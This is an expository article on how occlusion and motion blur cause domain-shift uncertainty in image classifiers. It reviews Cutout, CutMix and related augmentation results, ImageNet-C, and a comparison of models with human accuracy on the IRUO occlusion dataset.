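# Occlusion and Motion Noise in Image Classification: Which Shifts Can Be Learned and Which Cannot Be Modelled in Advance

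## Domain-shift uncertainty, and what occlusion and motion do to an image

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as dog, cat or stop sign. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are large formulas with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training tunes these weights on labelled example pictures. The pictures a classifier receives in use differ from those examples, for instance because a lamp post hides half of a dog or the camera moved while the shutter was open. Statisticians treat the training pictures as draws from one distribution and the new pictures as draws from a shifted version of it. Domain-shift uncertainty is the doubt that this shift creates about a prediction.

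Occlusion and motion noise are two everyday causes of domain-shift uncertainty. Occlusion occurs when part of an object in the image is covered. Motion noise occurs when the camera or the object moves during exposure and degrades the image, mainly by blurring it. A widely used survey of uncertainty in neural networks presents the two as contrasting examples, in which a network can learn to handle occlusion but motion noise may be impossible to model completely. How far that contrast holds depends on what "model" means and on what each distortion does to the pixels.

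### From pixels to class probabilities

A colour image reaches the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. From these the network computes one score $z_j$ for every class $j$. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k)}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and people usually read its probability as the model's confidence.

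Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same three probabilities as scores of 10, 9 and 8, so a picture that fits every class badly can produce the same output as one that fits a class well. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi et al., 2021) gives the example of a network trained only on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a bird. The network should split the probability evenly between the two classes, but this is very unlikely, because the bird's features fit one class slightly better than the other and softmax converts that difference into probability.

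Three types of model recur in research on distorted images. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture and needs an unbroken grid of pixels. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that any region removed from its input must therefore be filled with other pixel values. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, turns each into a list of numbers tagged with its position (a token), and computes how strongly each patch should draw on the others. An experimenter can delete a patch from its input without filling the gap. A vision-language model learns from images together with text, so it can name or describe what it is shown, or pick from written options.

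### Two ways of sorting uncertainty

Gawlikowski and colleagues, whose survey appeared in a journal version in 2023, sort the uncertainty of a prediction by where the input comes from:

- In-domain uncertainty concerns an input from the same distribution as the training data.
- Domain-shift uncertainty concerns an input from a shifted version of that distribution. Their example is a blurred picture of a dog.
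- Out-of-domain uncertainty concerns an input from far outside it, such as the bird that reaches the cat-and-dog network.

The network's knowledge of dogs still applies to the blurred dog, but the network cannot classify the bird correctly because "bird" is not one of its classes.

The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) calls a change in the distribution of inputs feature shift, or covariate shift, as when a model trained on photographs of dogs is given drawings of dogs. It calls a change in the distribution of labels label shift. Occlusion and blur are feature shifts, since they change the picture but not its true class. These terms do not correspond exactly to the survey's, because the textbook also counts a new and unknown class as feature shift, which would put the bird in the same category as the blurred dog.

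A separate division goes by cause. Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric, remains because the image does not hold enough information to settle the class. Model uncertainty, also called epistemic, comes from what the model has not learned, and better data or training could reduce it. The standard formula keeps the two apart:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

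Here $x$ is the image, $y$ the class, $D$ the training data and $\theta$ a setting of the weights. The term $p(\theta \mid D)$ measures how plausible each setting is after training, and the integral averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by that plausibility. Suppose the average is 50% dog and 50% cat. If every plausible setting gives 50–50, the doubt is data uncertainty. If half of the settings give "certainly dog" and the other half "certainly cat", the doubt is model uncertainty, and more training data could show which half is right.

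### The claim about occlusion and motion

In their survey, Gawlikowski and colleagues write that some errors that cause domain-shift uncertainty can be modelled and therefore reduced. For example, a network can learn occluded samples, for which they cite DeVries and Taylor's 2017 paper on Cutout, a method that erases squares from training images. They add that it is "difficult if not impossible to model all errors causing domain shift uncertainty", giving motion noise as an example and citing Kendall and Gal.

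That wording can be read in two ways. The weaker reading is that nobody can list and model every possible error, and motion noise is just one example. This is hard to dispute, but it leaves open whether motion noise by itself is manageable. The stronger reading is that motion noise in particular cannot be modelled completely, whereas occlusion can. Only this reading contrasts the two and could turn out to be wrong.

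The survey also seems to imply both that training can reduce the uncertainty from motion blur and that it cannot. In their list of the sources of uncertainty, Gawlikowski and colleagues put motion among the errors of the measurement system, next to sensor noise and mechanical stress. Measurement error is the only source on that list that they assign to data uncertainty, which, they write, cannot be explained away. Yet their example of domain shift is a blurred dog, and they place domain-shift uncertainty inside model uncertainty and hold that it falls when the training set covers the shifted domain.

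Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) run into the same problem in *MUAD*, a set of synthetic driving scenes for testing uncertainty estimates. They follow the survey's categories but class domain-shift uncertainty as aleatoric. They then say that more training data can reduce it, which contradicts the usual definition of aleatoric uncertainty.

### What Kendall and Gal wrote

*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) gives limited support for the claim that motion noise cannot be modelled in advance. It mentions motion noise once, alongside sensor noise, as an example of noise inherent in the observations, which leaves an uncertainty that collecting more data cannot reduce. Kendall and Gal ran no experiments on motion and do not claim that it is impossible to model.

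Their paper is in fact about modelling the uncertainty that such noise leaves behind. For a task like estimating the distance of each pixel, their network outputs a prediction $\hat y$ and also a variance $\sigma^2$, its own estimate of how far off the prediction may be. In its simplest form the training penalty for each pixel is

$$\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2$$

A larger variance reduces the penalty for an error but increases the logarithmic term in the loss. With an error of 2, the loss is 2.0 at a variance of 1, about 1.2 at a variance of 4, and about 1.5 at a variance of 16. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, so the network learns where its errors tend to be large without anyone labelling the noise. "Modelling motion noise" can therefore mean either predicting how much uncertainty it leaves or reproducing the distortion well enough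 to train on it. The survey's contrast with occlusion depends on the second meaning, which Kendall and Gal did not address.

They trained a network to label every pixel of road scenes, using a quarter, half and then all of a training set. As the training data increased, their measure of model uncertainty fell from 1.96 to 1.66 to 1.36, while their measure of data uncertainty showed no trend (0.106, 0.156 and 0.111). When they gave the fully trained network indoor scenes, model uncertainty rose to 11.8. They conclude that data uncertainty, unlike model uncertainty, does not rise on unfamiliar images. Their results for distance estimation agree with that (0.485 on familiar scenes, 0.461 on unfamiliar ones), but in the labelling task data uncertainty more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. A network learns to estimate data uncertainty from its training images, so that estimate, like its other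 outputs, can be wrong on shifted images.

In the distance maps, data uncertainty was high at occlusion boundaries, the edges where one object starts to hide another. This complicates the survey's contrast, because the work cited for motion as irreducible noise also found some of the same kind of uncertainty around occlusion.

### Reducible by which data?

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the common definition of model uncertainty as whatever enough data would remove. Its counterexample is a hidden fact about which the training data carries no information at any sample size, although a single observation from another source would reveal it. Uncertainty about that fact is a lack of knowledge, yet more of the same data does not reduce it. The paper proposes specifying which data one may collect, and splitting model uncertainty into a part that shrinks with more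 samples from the same source and a part that shrinks only when the source changes.

Blur fits this scheme well. A model would learn almost nothing about how a dog looks in motion blur from a million more sharp photographs of dogs, but it could learn this from blurred ones. Kendall and Gal use "more data" to mean more of the same, whereas "covering the shifted domain" in the survey means adding data from a new source, so both statements can be true.

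The boundary also depends on how the terms are defined. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes two schools. One defines aleatoric uncertainty as whatever remains for the best model within a chosen class of models, while the other counts only what no possible model could remove because the input lacks the necessary features. The second definition is safer for distorted images because it ties data uncertainty to the image rather than to the limits of a particular network.

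### What covering does to the pixels

A simple formula describes occlusion. Let $x$ be the original image, $o$ an image of the occluder, and $m$ a mask of the same size that is 1 where the occluder covers the scene and 0 elsewhere. The new image is

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot o$$

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0, the original pixel survives untouched. Where it is 1, the new pixel contains only the occluder. Values in between describe something half-transparent, such as a dirty window: with a mask value of 0.5, an original brightness of 0.8 and an occluder brightness of 0.1, the result is 0.45, and anyone who knew the mask and the occluder could work back to 0.8. Behind a solid occluder there is nothing to work back from.

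Many experiments leave the occluder term out of the formula. In *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness* (2019), the altered image is the original multiplied by a random mask, so the missing pixels become zeros. The sample pictures, of traffic signs and small everyday objects, have lost 90% of their pixels. The reasoning is that neighbouring pixels in natural images are strongly correlated, so many can be dropped without a large loss of accuracy. Scattered gaps are a mild case, however, because a lamp post hides a whole connected region, including the neighbours that might have stood in for a missing pixel.

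### What motion does to the pixels

A camera sensor adds up light for as long as the shutter is open. If the camera or the object moves in that time, light from one point of the scene spreads over several pixels. *Parametric Object Motion from Blur* (2016) models each pixel as the sum of the light that falls on it during the exposure, plus sensor noise. *BARD-GS* (2025), a method for reconstructing moving scenes from blurred pictures, approximates this continuous sum with an average of $n$ sharp images from successive moments.

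If every point moves in the same way, the average simplifies to

$$x' = k * x + n$$

where $n$ now stands for the sensor noise and $*$ for convolution, the operation that replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights form the blur kernel $k$, a small array that states how the light of one point spreads. *Single Image Optical Flow Estimation with an Event Camera* (2020) gives the two conditions on it: no weight is negative, and the weights sum to 1, so blur moves light around without adding or removing any. For a very short exposure the kernel shrinks to a single point and the image stays sharp. In real scenes the kernel can differ from pixel to pixel.

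Take a straight horizontal path of 8 pixels. An object that crosses the picture at 800 pixels per second leaves such a trail in an exposure of one hundredth of a second. The kernel has eight equal weights of 1/8, and the blurred image is the average of eight copies of the sharp one, each shifted by one more pixel. Now let the sharp image consist of vertical stripes whose brightness rises and falls smoothly, as a sine wave. If the stripes repeat every 8 pixels, the eight copies run through exactly one full cycle at every point. Bright and dark cancel, and the result is uniform grey. In general, stripes with a period of $P$ pixels keep this fraction of their contrast:

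$$\left|\frac{\sin(8\pi/P)}{8\sin(\pi/P)}\right|$$

| Period of the stripes | Contrast left after an 8-pixel blur |
|---|---|
| 32 pixels | about 90% |
| 16 pixels | about 64% |
| 8 pixels | 0% |
| 6 pixels | about 22%, with light and dark swapped |
| 4 pixels | 0% |

Broad shapes survive and fine texture largely disappears. The row for 6 pixels is unusual because the stripes remain faintly visible with light bands where dark ones should be, so the blurred image contains detail that the scene never had. Stripes that run along the direction of motion keep all their contrast, because every shifted copy is identical.

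How much of the weakened detail is lost depends on sensor noise. Without noise, someone who knew the kernel could restore the 16-pixel stripes by multiplying them by about 1.6 and the 6-pixel stripes by multiplying them by about 4.6, though no factor would restore the 8-pixel stripes. With noise, restoring the 6-pixel stripes also multiplies the noise by about 4.6.

A solid occluder removes all information from the area it covers and leaves the rest of the image intact, whereas motion blur affects the entire moving region and removes some details but not others, depending on their size and direction.

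### Lost information and unfamiliar appearance

Occlusion and motion both harm a classifier by removing some information about the class and by making what remains look unlike the training images. These two problems call for different remedies.

Suppose two equally common dog breeds differ only in their ears, and an occluder covers the ears. The best possible classifier is then right half of the time, and no training can improve on that. This is data uncertainty in the strict sense. If the occluder covers the legs instead, the visible ears still determine the breed, so a classifier that fails does so because the unfamiliar object disrupts its computation. This failure is model uncertainty, and training on partly covered dogs may well fix it.

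Jain and colleagues showed that the appearance of an occlusion can by itself have a large effect on predictions. They blacked out square patches of photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled pictures in a thousand classes, and gave the images to ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. The network classified a flatworm with random patches missing as a "crossword puzzle". Across many images, its predictions drifted towards a few classes that resemble the pattern of black squares, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and with a quarter of the image gone they were mostly unrelated to the content. Lost information cannot explain this, because the most relevant parts of the image were still there.

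Two comparisons support that interpretation. When the team deleted the same kind of patches from a vision transformer's input instead of blacking them out, the model kept its original predictions even with large parts of the image missing. That is suggestive, although the two networks also differ in other ways. Retraining is a cleaner test. After the team retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out at random, removing patches changed its predictions far less often, even though just as much of the image was missing, because the network had become familiar with black patches.

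*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tests the opposite case, in which information is removed but the appearance stays the same. Ortiz gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older vision-language model, 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, once with up to 18 frames per video and once with 6. The frames were equally sharp in both conditions, but the smaller set held less evidence about what happened and in what order. The model's median stated confidence was 0.9 both times. Ortiz argues that most work on shifted inputs has studied changes that may leave enough evidence to answer, and that removing evidence is a separate problem. That distinction also applies to image classification, although the figures do not, because the task was video question answering.

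It also eases the tension in the survey. Motion blur and occlusion both cause data uncertainty to the extent that they remove detail needed to identify the class, and model uncertainty to the extent that the resulting images differ from those the network was trained on. The share of each depends on the severity of the distortion and on the classes. An 8-pixel blur hardly matters for telling a dog from a lorry, but it may make it impossible to tell two breeds apart by their fur.

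### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Much of the evidence on distorted images comes from two test sets introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). ImageNet-C contains 75 altered versions of the ImageNet validation set, made by applying 15 computer-generated distortions at five severities each. CIFAR-10-C applies the same idea to CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so an 8-pixel blur would span a quarter of an image's width.

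| Group | Distortions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

To score a classifier on one distortion, they add up its error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. ResNet-50 scored 78% on motion blur in 2019, meaning it made 78% as many errors as AlexNet. They discourage training on the 15 distortions because they want to measure how a classifier handles distortions it was not trained on, and they supply four extra ones for use during development.

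The balance between the two harms changes across the five severity levels. According to *GEM-FI* (2026), which introduces a method for estimating uncertainty, a model can still extract enough evidence for the class at mild levels on CIFAR-10-C, so data uncertainty need not rise much. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a model's internal representation of images, leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the distortion often obscures the object and makes classification impractical. An average over all five levels therefore includes some errors that training could remove and some that are impossible to remove.

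The 15 distortions include motion blur but not plain occlusion. Snow and frost cover parts of the picture, and spatter, one of the four extra distortions, imitates rain or mud on the lens, but none of them puts one solid object in front of another. The standard scores therefore measure performance under motion blur directly, but they provide very little evidence about occlusion, such as a dog behind a lamp post. Evidence on occlusion has to come from separate experiments with their own images and measures of severity, and no common scale relates a half-covered object to a blur of severity 3.

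## Cutout: training with erased squares

Gawlikowski and colleagues base their example of a learnable shift on Cutout. DeVries and Taylor (2017) gave occlusion as their main motivation for the method in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*. Objects are often partly hidden in real pictures, they argued, so a network should be trained on partly hidden objects. They also had the more general aim of regularisation, which means keeping a network from memorising its training images at the expense of its performance on new ones. Their experiments measured only how well Cutout regularises.

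### How Cutout alters an image

The procedure has five steps:

1. Shift and scale the pixel values of the whole dataset so that their average is zero.
2. Whenever an image comes up in training, pick one of its pixels at random.
3. Centre a square of fixed size on that pixel and set everything inside it to zero, which is now the average value.
4. If the square runs over the edge of the image, blank only the part that lies inside.
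5. Train on the altered image with its original label.

The network sees each image many times during training, with the square in a new place each time. After training it receives whole images.

Letting the square run over the edge of the image was critical for good results. On a 32-by-32 image, a 16-pixel square hides 25% of the picture when it lies fully inside, but only about 6% when its centre falls on a corner. The average over all positions is 19%. DeVries and Taylor think the network needs some examples in which most of the image is visible. Keeping the square inside the image but applying it only half the time worked about as well.

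The first version of Cutout recorded where the network's features responded most strongly to each image and blanked those regions on the next pass, which often removed heads, legs or wheels. Random squares performed just as well, so the final version uses them instead.

### The size of the square and the gains on whole images

To choose the size of the erased square, DeVries and Taylor held back 10% of the training images, trained on the rest with squares of different sizes, and compared accuracy on the held-back images. Accuracy rose with the size of the square up to an optimum and then fell, eventually below that of a network trained without Cutout. They chose squares 16 pixels wide for CIFAR-10, 8 for CIFAR-100 (images of the same size in 100 classes) and 20 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They attribute the smaller square for CIFAR-100 to its finer classes, such as maple,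 oak and willow, where small details matter more than the wider context. The size was therefore chosen for accuracy on whole images, without regard to how much of an object a real occluder hides.

| Test set | Network | Error without Cutout | Error with Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 4.72% | 3.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 3.87% | 3.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 22.46% | 21.96% |
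| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 18.80% | 18.41% |
| SVHN | WideResNet | 1.60% | 1.30% |

The CIFAR networks also trained on randomly mirrored and shifted copies of the images, so Cutout's gains are in addition to those from the usual augmentation. With a stronger network, Cutout reached 2.56% error on CIFAR-10 and 15.20% on CIFAR-100, the best results at the time.

The Cutout paper shows that training on occluded images improves accuracy on clean ones. All its test images were unoccluded, so it doesn't show whether the network also classifies occluded objects well. The citation therefore only partly supports the survey's claim about occlusion, though other teams have tested networks trained this way on occluded images.

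### Early tests on covered images

Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*, proposed a method closely related to Cutout in the same month. Their method alters each training image with a probability of one half. It fills a rectangle of random shape, covering between 2% and 40% of the image, with random pixel values. On whole CIFAR-10 images, this lowered the error of an 18-layer ResNet from 5.17% to 4.31%.

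They then covered parts of the CIFAR-10 test images with the same kind of rectangle. With half of the image covered, the network trained in the standard way had an error rate of 75.04%, and the one trained with Random Erasing had an error rate of 56.36%. This is a clear improvement, even though more of the image was covered than in any training example. The error rate is still high, given that random guessing among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time.

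*Hide-and-Seek* (Singh and Lee, 2017) removes several separate regions at once to make networks locate whole objects instead of just their most distinctive part. The extended version (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2018) divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 16 patches and hides each with a probability of one half, so a dog may lose its head and hind legs while its body stays visible. It fills the gaps with the training set's average colour because a filter in the network's first layer computes a weighted sum of pixel values, and an average-coloured patch gives on average the same sum as a real one. The results of Zhong and colleagues agree with this reasoning. Filling with the average colour gave an error of 4.35% on whole images, against 4.62% for black and 4.85% for white.

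Singh and colleagues write that their network becomes robust to occlusion, but their main evidence is indirect. Their method hides nothing at test time, so the rise in ImageNet accuracy from 76.15% to 77.20% was measured on complete images.

Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, fill the erased rectangle with the same region of another training image and mix the labels in proportion to area. A dog picture with 40% of its area taken from a cat picture gets the label 60% dog, 40% cat. They tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet images with a central square of increasing size blacked out, and on images with everything outside the square blacked out. Cutout and CutMix both made the network much more robust in both tests. CutMix nearly matched Cutout, although CutMix training doesn't black out any part of an image.

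Chun, Oh and colleagues (2020) quantified this comparison in *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*. They placed a black square half as wide as the image in the centre of each test image, covering a quarter of its area. They also included Mixup, which blends two whole images and their labels.

| Training | CIFAR-100, whole | CIFAR-100, covered | ImageNet, whole | ImageNet, covered |
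|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.5% | 72.2% | 23.7% | 46.0% |
| Mixup | 15.6% | 56.8% | 22.6% | 44.2% |
| CutMix | 14.2% | 32.2% | 21.6% | 30.1% |
| Cutout | 16.5% | 27.0% | 22.9% | 29.7% |

(All figures are error rates.)

These results help separate errors caused by lost information from errors caused by unfamiliar appearance. On CIFAR-100, the black square raised the error by 56 points after standard training but by only 10 after Cutout. The same pixels were missing in both cases, so lost information can account for at most 10 of the 56 points. The rest came from model uncertainty, which training with Cutout removed. On ImageNet, the increases were 22 and 7 points, respectively.

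The test favours Cutout, however. In the CutMix paper, which comes from largely the same team, the Cutout squares measured 16 pixels on CIFAR-100 and 112 on ImageNet. The test squares are the same sizes, and the reported error rates on whole images are identical, so these are probably the same networks. The Cutout networks were thus tested on squares of the same size and colour as those they had trained on. The CutMix result is stronger evidence that a network can learn to cope with missing parts in general, since CutMix never used black squares.

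### Training at several severities

In *Now You See Me*, Gunasekaran and Jaiman (2023) varied how much of the object was hidden in both training and testing. They used photographs of cars in 177 classes, mostly defined by make, model and year, and cropped each picture to the car. They then covered 13%, 23% or 33% of it with random pixels, a uniform colour or a piece of a real image. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-101 with random pixels as the occluder.

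| Covered in the test | Trained on whole cars | Trained with 13% covered | Trained at the severity of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.4% | 89.6% | 89.4% |
| 13% | 77.8% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| 23% | 62.9% | 80.1% | 81.9% |
| 33% | 45.7% | 70.6% | 72.9% |

Training with a small occluder gave most of the benefit of training with a large one, even when the test images had large occluders. When 33% of the car was covered, training with 33% coverage raised accuracy by 27 points, and training with 13% coverage raised it by 25. Training with the small occluder also did not reduce accuracy on fully visible cars. Designers therefore do not need to know in advance how much of the object will be hidden, at least within this range.

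Even the best-prepared network lost about 17 points when a third of the car was covered. Some of that loss may come from data uncertainty, because two model years of the same car can differ only in a lamp or a grille, which an occluder can hide. The occluders were artificial, and Gunasekaran and Jaiman left testing with real ones to future work.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The results so far all come from convolutional networks, and newer models may have less to gain. *MergeMix* (2025), which proposes another way of mixing training images, tests DeiT-Small, a small vision transformer, on ImageNet with up to 90% of the image occluded. After plain training, its accuracy was 75.5% on whole images and 67.9% on half-occluded ones. With CutMix, accuracy was 80.2% and 72.9%. CutMix therefore added 4.7 points on whole images and 5.0 points on half-occluded ones, so it made the model better overall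 but barely more robust to occlusion in particular. For the ResNet-50 tested by Chun and colleagues, the advantage grew from 2 points on whole images to 16 under the black square.

The comparison is loose because the two tests differ in more than the network, but it fits the experiment by Jain and colleagues, in which a vision transformer kept its predictions when they deleted patches from its input. If a missing patch disturbs a transformer less to begin with, training with erased squares has less to correct. *OASIC* (2026), which introduces a method for classifying occluded objects, reports that transformers still lose accuracy under strong or structured occlusion.

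Erasing can also lower accuracy when the classes depend on fine detail. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AGVBench*, compared 30 augmentation methods for vein recognition, which identifies people by the pattern of blood vessels in a palm or finger. When they covered up to half of the image with square masks, networks trained with Cutout or CutMix stayed stable while those trained with other methods degraded. On whole images from one palm-vein dataset, however, Cutout lowered accuracy in all five networks reported. The loss ranged from about 1 point for ResNet-18 (71.5% to 70.6%) to about 7 points for a network built for veins (59.7% to 52.8%). This extends DeVries and Taylor's finding that the square had to be smaller for 100 classes than for 10.

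*CA-Cut* (2025) tests erased squares with natural occluders, although its task is not classification. A robot driving beneath a crop canopy has to locate the crop rows in its camera image while leaves repeatedly block its view. Training with erased squares located the rows more accurately than traditional augmentation alone. Concentrating the squares near the crop rows cut the average error by a further 20.8% in one setting. Targeting had not helped Cutout on CIFAR, perhaps because the object fills most of those small images and a random square usually covers part of it anyway.

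### No transfer to noise and blur

Erasing squares does not seem to teach a network to handle degraded images in general, as there is no sign of a benefit on CIFAR-10-C. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) reports this comparison alongside tests of its own augmentation method. Averaged over four networks, Cutout lowered the error on clean CIFAR-10 images from 5.4% to 4.9% but raised it on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0% to 30.2%. CutMix did about the same, with 5.0% and 30.3%. The differences are small, and one of the four networks did marginally better on CIFAR-10-C with Cutout.

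An average over 15 distortions can hide larger effects. Chun and colleagues broke the results down by type on a CIFAR-100 version of the benchmark:

| Training | Black square | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.2% | 74.6% | 46.8% |
| Cutout | 27.0% | 89.8% | 51.4% |
| Added Gaussian noise | 73.2% | 54.6% | 48.4% |

(All figures are error rates.)

Each augmentation reduced errors only on the distortion it resembled. Cutout raised errors considerably on noise and somewhat on blur. On ImageNet-C, this harm mostly disappeared. Error relative to AlexNet went from 78.6% to 79.9% on noise and from 86.6% to 85.4% on blur. Across both datasets, Cutout offers little or no protection against blur, and the harm it does varies.

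The likely reason is that erasing a square leaves every pixel outside it unchanged, so the network can still rely on any fine texture there. Blur weakens fine texture across the whole blurred region, and noise obscures it. Hendrycks and colleagues tested for this dependence by adding faint wave patterns, from coarse to very fine, to the CIFAR-10 test images. Coarse patterns did little damage to a standard network, but fine ones raised its error rate above 80%. The network trained with Cutout showed a similar weakness.

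### Missing parts and misleading parts

If a network can recognise almost every dog in its training set by the head, standard training does little to make it use other features. When a square hides the head in some of the images, only the legs, tail and fur can reduce the training error on those images, so training strengthens the weights that respond to them. The erased pixels have to form a connected region for this to work. Zhong and colleagues found that erasing one rectangle lowered the error on whole images from 5.17% to 4.31%, while replacing about as many scattered pixels with random values raised it to 6.52%.

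Two observations support this account. DeVries and Taylor found a larger number of strong responses in the deeper layers of a network trained with Cutout, which they took as a sign that the network uses a wider variety of features. Yun and colleagues mapped which regions of a picture contributed most to the class score, and found that with Cutout these included less distinctive parts, such as the belly of a Saint Bernard.

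Using several parts of an object compensates for lost information only if the visible parts are enough to determine the class, and erasing during training can leave too little. *IPF-RDA* (2025), which proposes a way to protect important regions, warns that a random square may remove the decisive detail or the entire object. If the square covers a whole dog, the image is still labelled "dog", and the network can lower its training error only by predicting the class from the background.

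A real occluder adds a further difficulty because it can contain strong evidence for the wrong class, as when a cat sits in front of a dog. Cutout never shows the network such a conflict, since an erased square contains no evidence for any class. CutMix does, but it also changes the label, so the network learns to report both animals in proportion to their area instead of ignoring the one in front. If the pasted patch covers more than half of the image, the label gives more weight to the patch's class, even when the dog is still easy to recognise.

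In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020) found that training convolutional networks with masked-out patches had limited effect on their performance on vehicles partly hidden by artificial or real occluders. The networks still did substantially worse on these than on fully visible vehicles. They suggest that occluders may vary too much in shape and appearance to simulate easily. The survey gives nearly the same reason for treating motion noise as the harder case.

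## Objects behind real occluders: models and people compared

Erased squares are easy to produce and measure, but in a real scene a dog may be hidden by a fence, a sofa or another dog. In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (2024), Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues tested classifiers on images with real occluders and showed some of the same images to people. Their dataset, Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO), holds about 88,000 pictures in 23 classes, such as parrot, tiger, fish and person.

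The pictures come from videos in which each object is labelled as unoccluded, up to half hidden, or more than half hidden. The team cropped each object out of its frame, leaving a narrow margin around it. No object appears in both the training and test pictures, so no model could score well by memorizing individual objects.

The study compared 14 combinations of network and training method. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned only on unoccluded IRUO images. The study therefore shows how well models handle occlusion they were not prepared for. It does not test the survey's claim that a network can learn occluded samples.

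### Why human accuracy stands in for the best possible accuracy

Even the best possible classifier makes more errors when the parts that identify an object are hidden, so Kassaw and colleagues call a model robust if its accuracy falls no faster than that classifier's as occlusion increases. Nobody can calculate the best possible accuracy for real photographs, so they used human accuracy as an estimate.

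If people can reliably name the object, the image must contain enough information to identify its class. But a better classifier might succeed where people fail, so human accuracy is closer to a lower limit on the best possible accuracy than to a measurement of it.

Twenty people each labelled 200 images, which took about an hour. The images came from a set of 552, with eight for each class at each level, so about seven people saw each image. A computer program led them to the class through a series of narrowing questions, because people cannot choose among 23 classes at once as easily as a network can. The team then excluded two participants who did consistently worse than others on the same images, which raised the human average.

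Video frames are often blurred, and many objects in them are small, so errors on them may have nothing to do with occlusion. The team therefore also required the 552 images to meet a minimum object size of 10,000 pixels and a minimum sharpness, measured by how abruptly brightness changes across the image. They chose both thresholds so that the best models would reach about 90% accuracy on unoccluded objects.

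This filter greatly reduces the measured effect of occlusion. The best model was Swin-B, a vision transformer, trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of images. Its accuracy was 17 points lower on objects more than half hidden than on unoccluded objects in the filtered images, and 30 points lower (59.7% against 89.4%) in the full test set. Occluded objects in ordinary video are probably often small or blurred as well, and the comparison with people excludes such cases.

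### How close the best model came to people

| | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin-B with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 79.9% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |
| CompositionalNet | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |

(All figures are accuracy on the filtered images. ResNeXt-50 and VGG-16 are convolutional networks, and CompositionalNet is a design made for occlusion.)

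From the first column to the last, people lost 14.7 points and Swin-B lost 16.8. If the human loss is roughly the loss caused by missing information, then data uncertainty explains most of Swin-B's loss, and only about 2 points are left for model uncertainty. The black squares on CIFAR-100 gave the opposite result, since training with Cutout removed most of the extra errors. A classifier that beat people on the images with real occluders would change the estimate, because it would show that the images hold more information than people use.

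People's lead over Swin-B is also uncertain. Each level has only 184 images, so a gap of 2.8 points is about five images.

An earlier comparison found a much wider gap. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, pasted two to four unrelated objects over pictures of vehicles, hiding at least 60% of the vehicle in most of them. People scored 93.3% and the best standard network, VGG-16, scored 62.6%. The networks were older than those in IRUO, which explains part of the difference. The scoring also favoured people, because they could type any name while the networks had to pick one of five vehicle classes. The team discarded 5,359 of the 25,000 human answers because they fitted none of the classes or more than one. Counting those answers as errors would lower human accuracy to about 73%, still ahead of VGG-16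 but by much less.

### Accuracy on clear images predicts accuracy under occlusion

ResNeXt-50 trailed people by 18.0 points on objects more than half hidden, but it already trailed them by 14.8 points on unoccluded ones. On the full test set, no model's rank among the 14 changed by more than three places between unoccluded and heavily occluded objects. Kassaw and colleagues conclude that none of the models has an advantage specific to occlusion, and that improving accuracy on clear images also improves it on occluded ones.

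Mixup and CutMix, the method that pastes a rectangle from another training image, made little difference. With more than half of the object hidden, the full test set gives these accuracies:

| Network | Neither | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 | 49.6% | 49.0% | 48.0% |
| DeiT-B | 57.4% | 56.8% | 56.7% |
| Swin-B | 59.4% | 59.7% | 58.1% |

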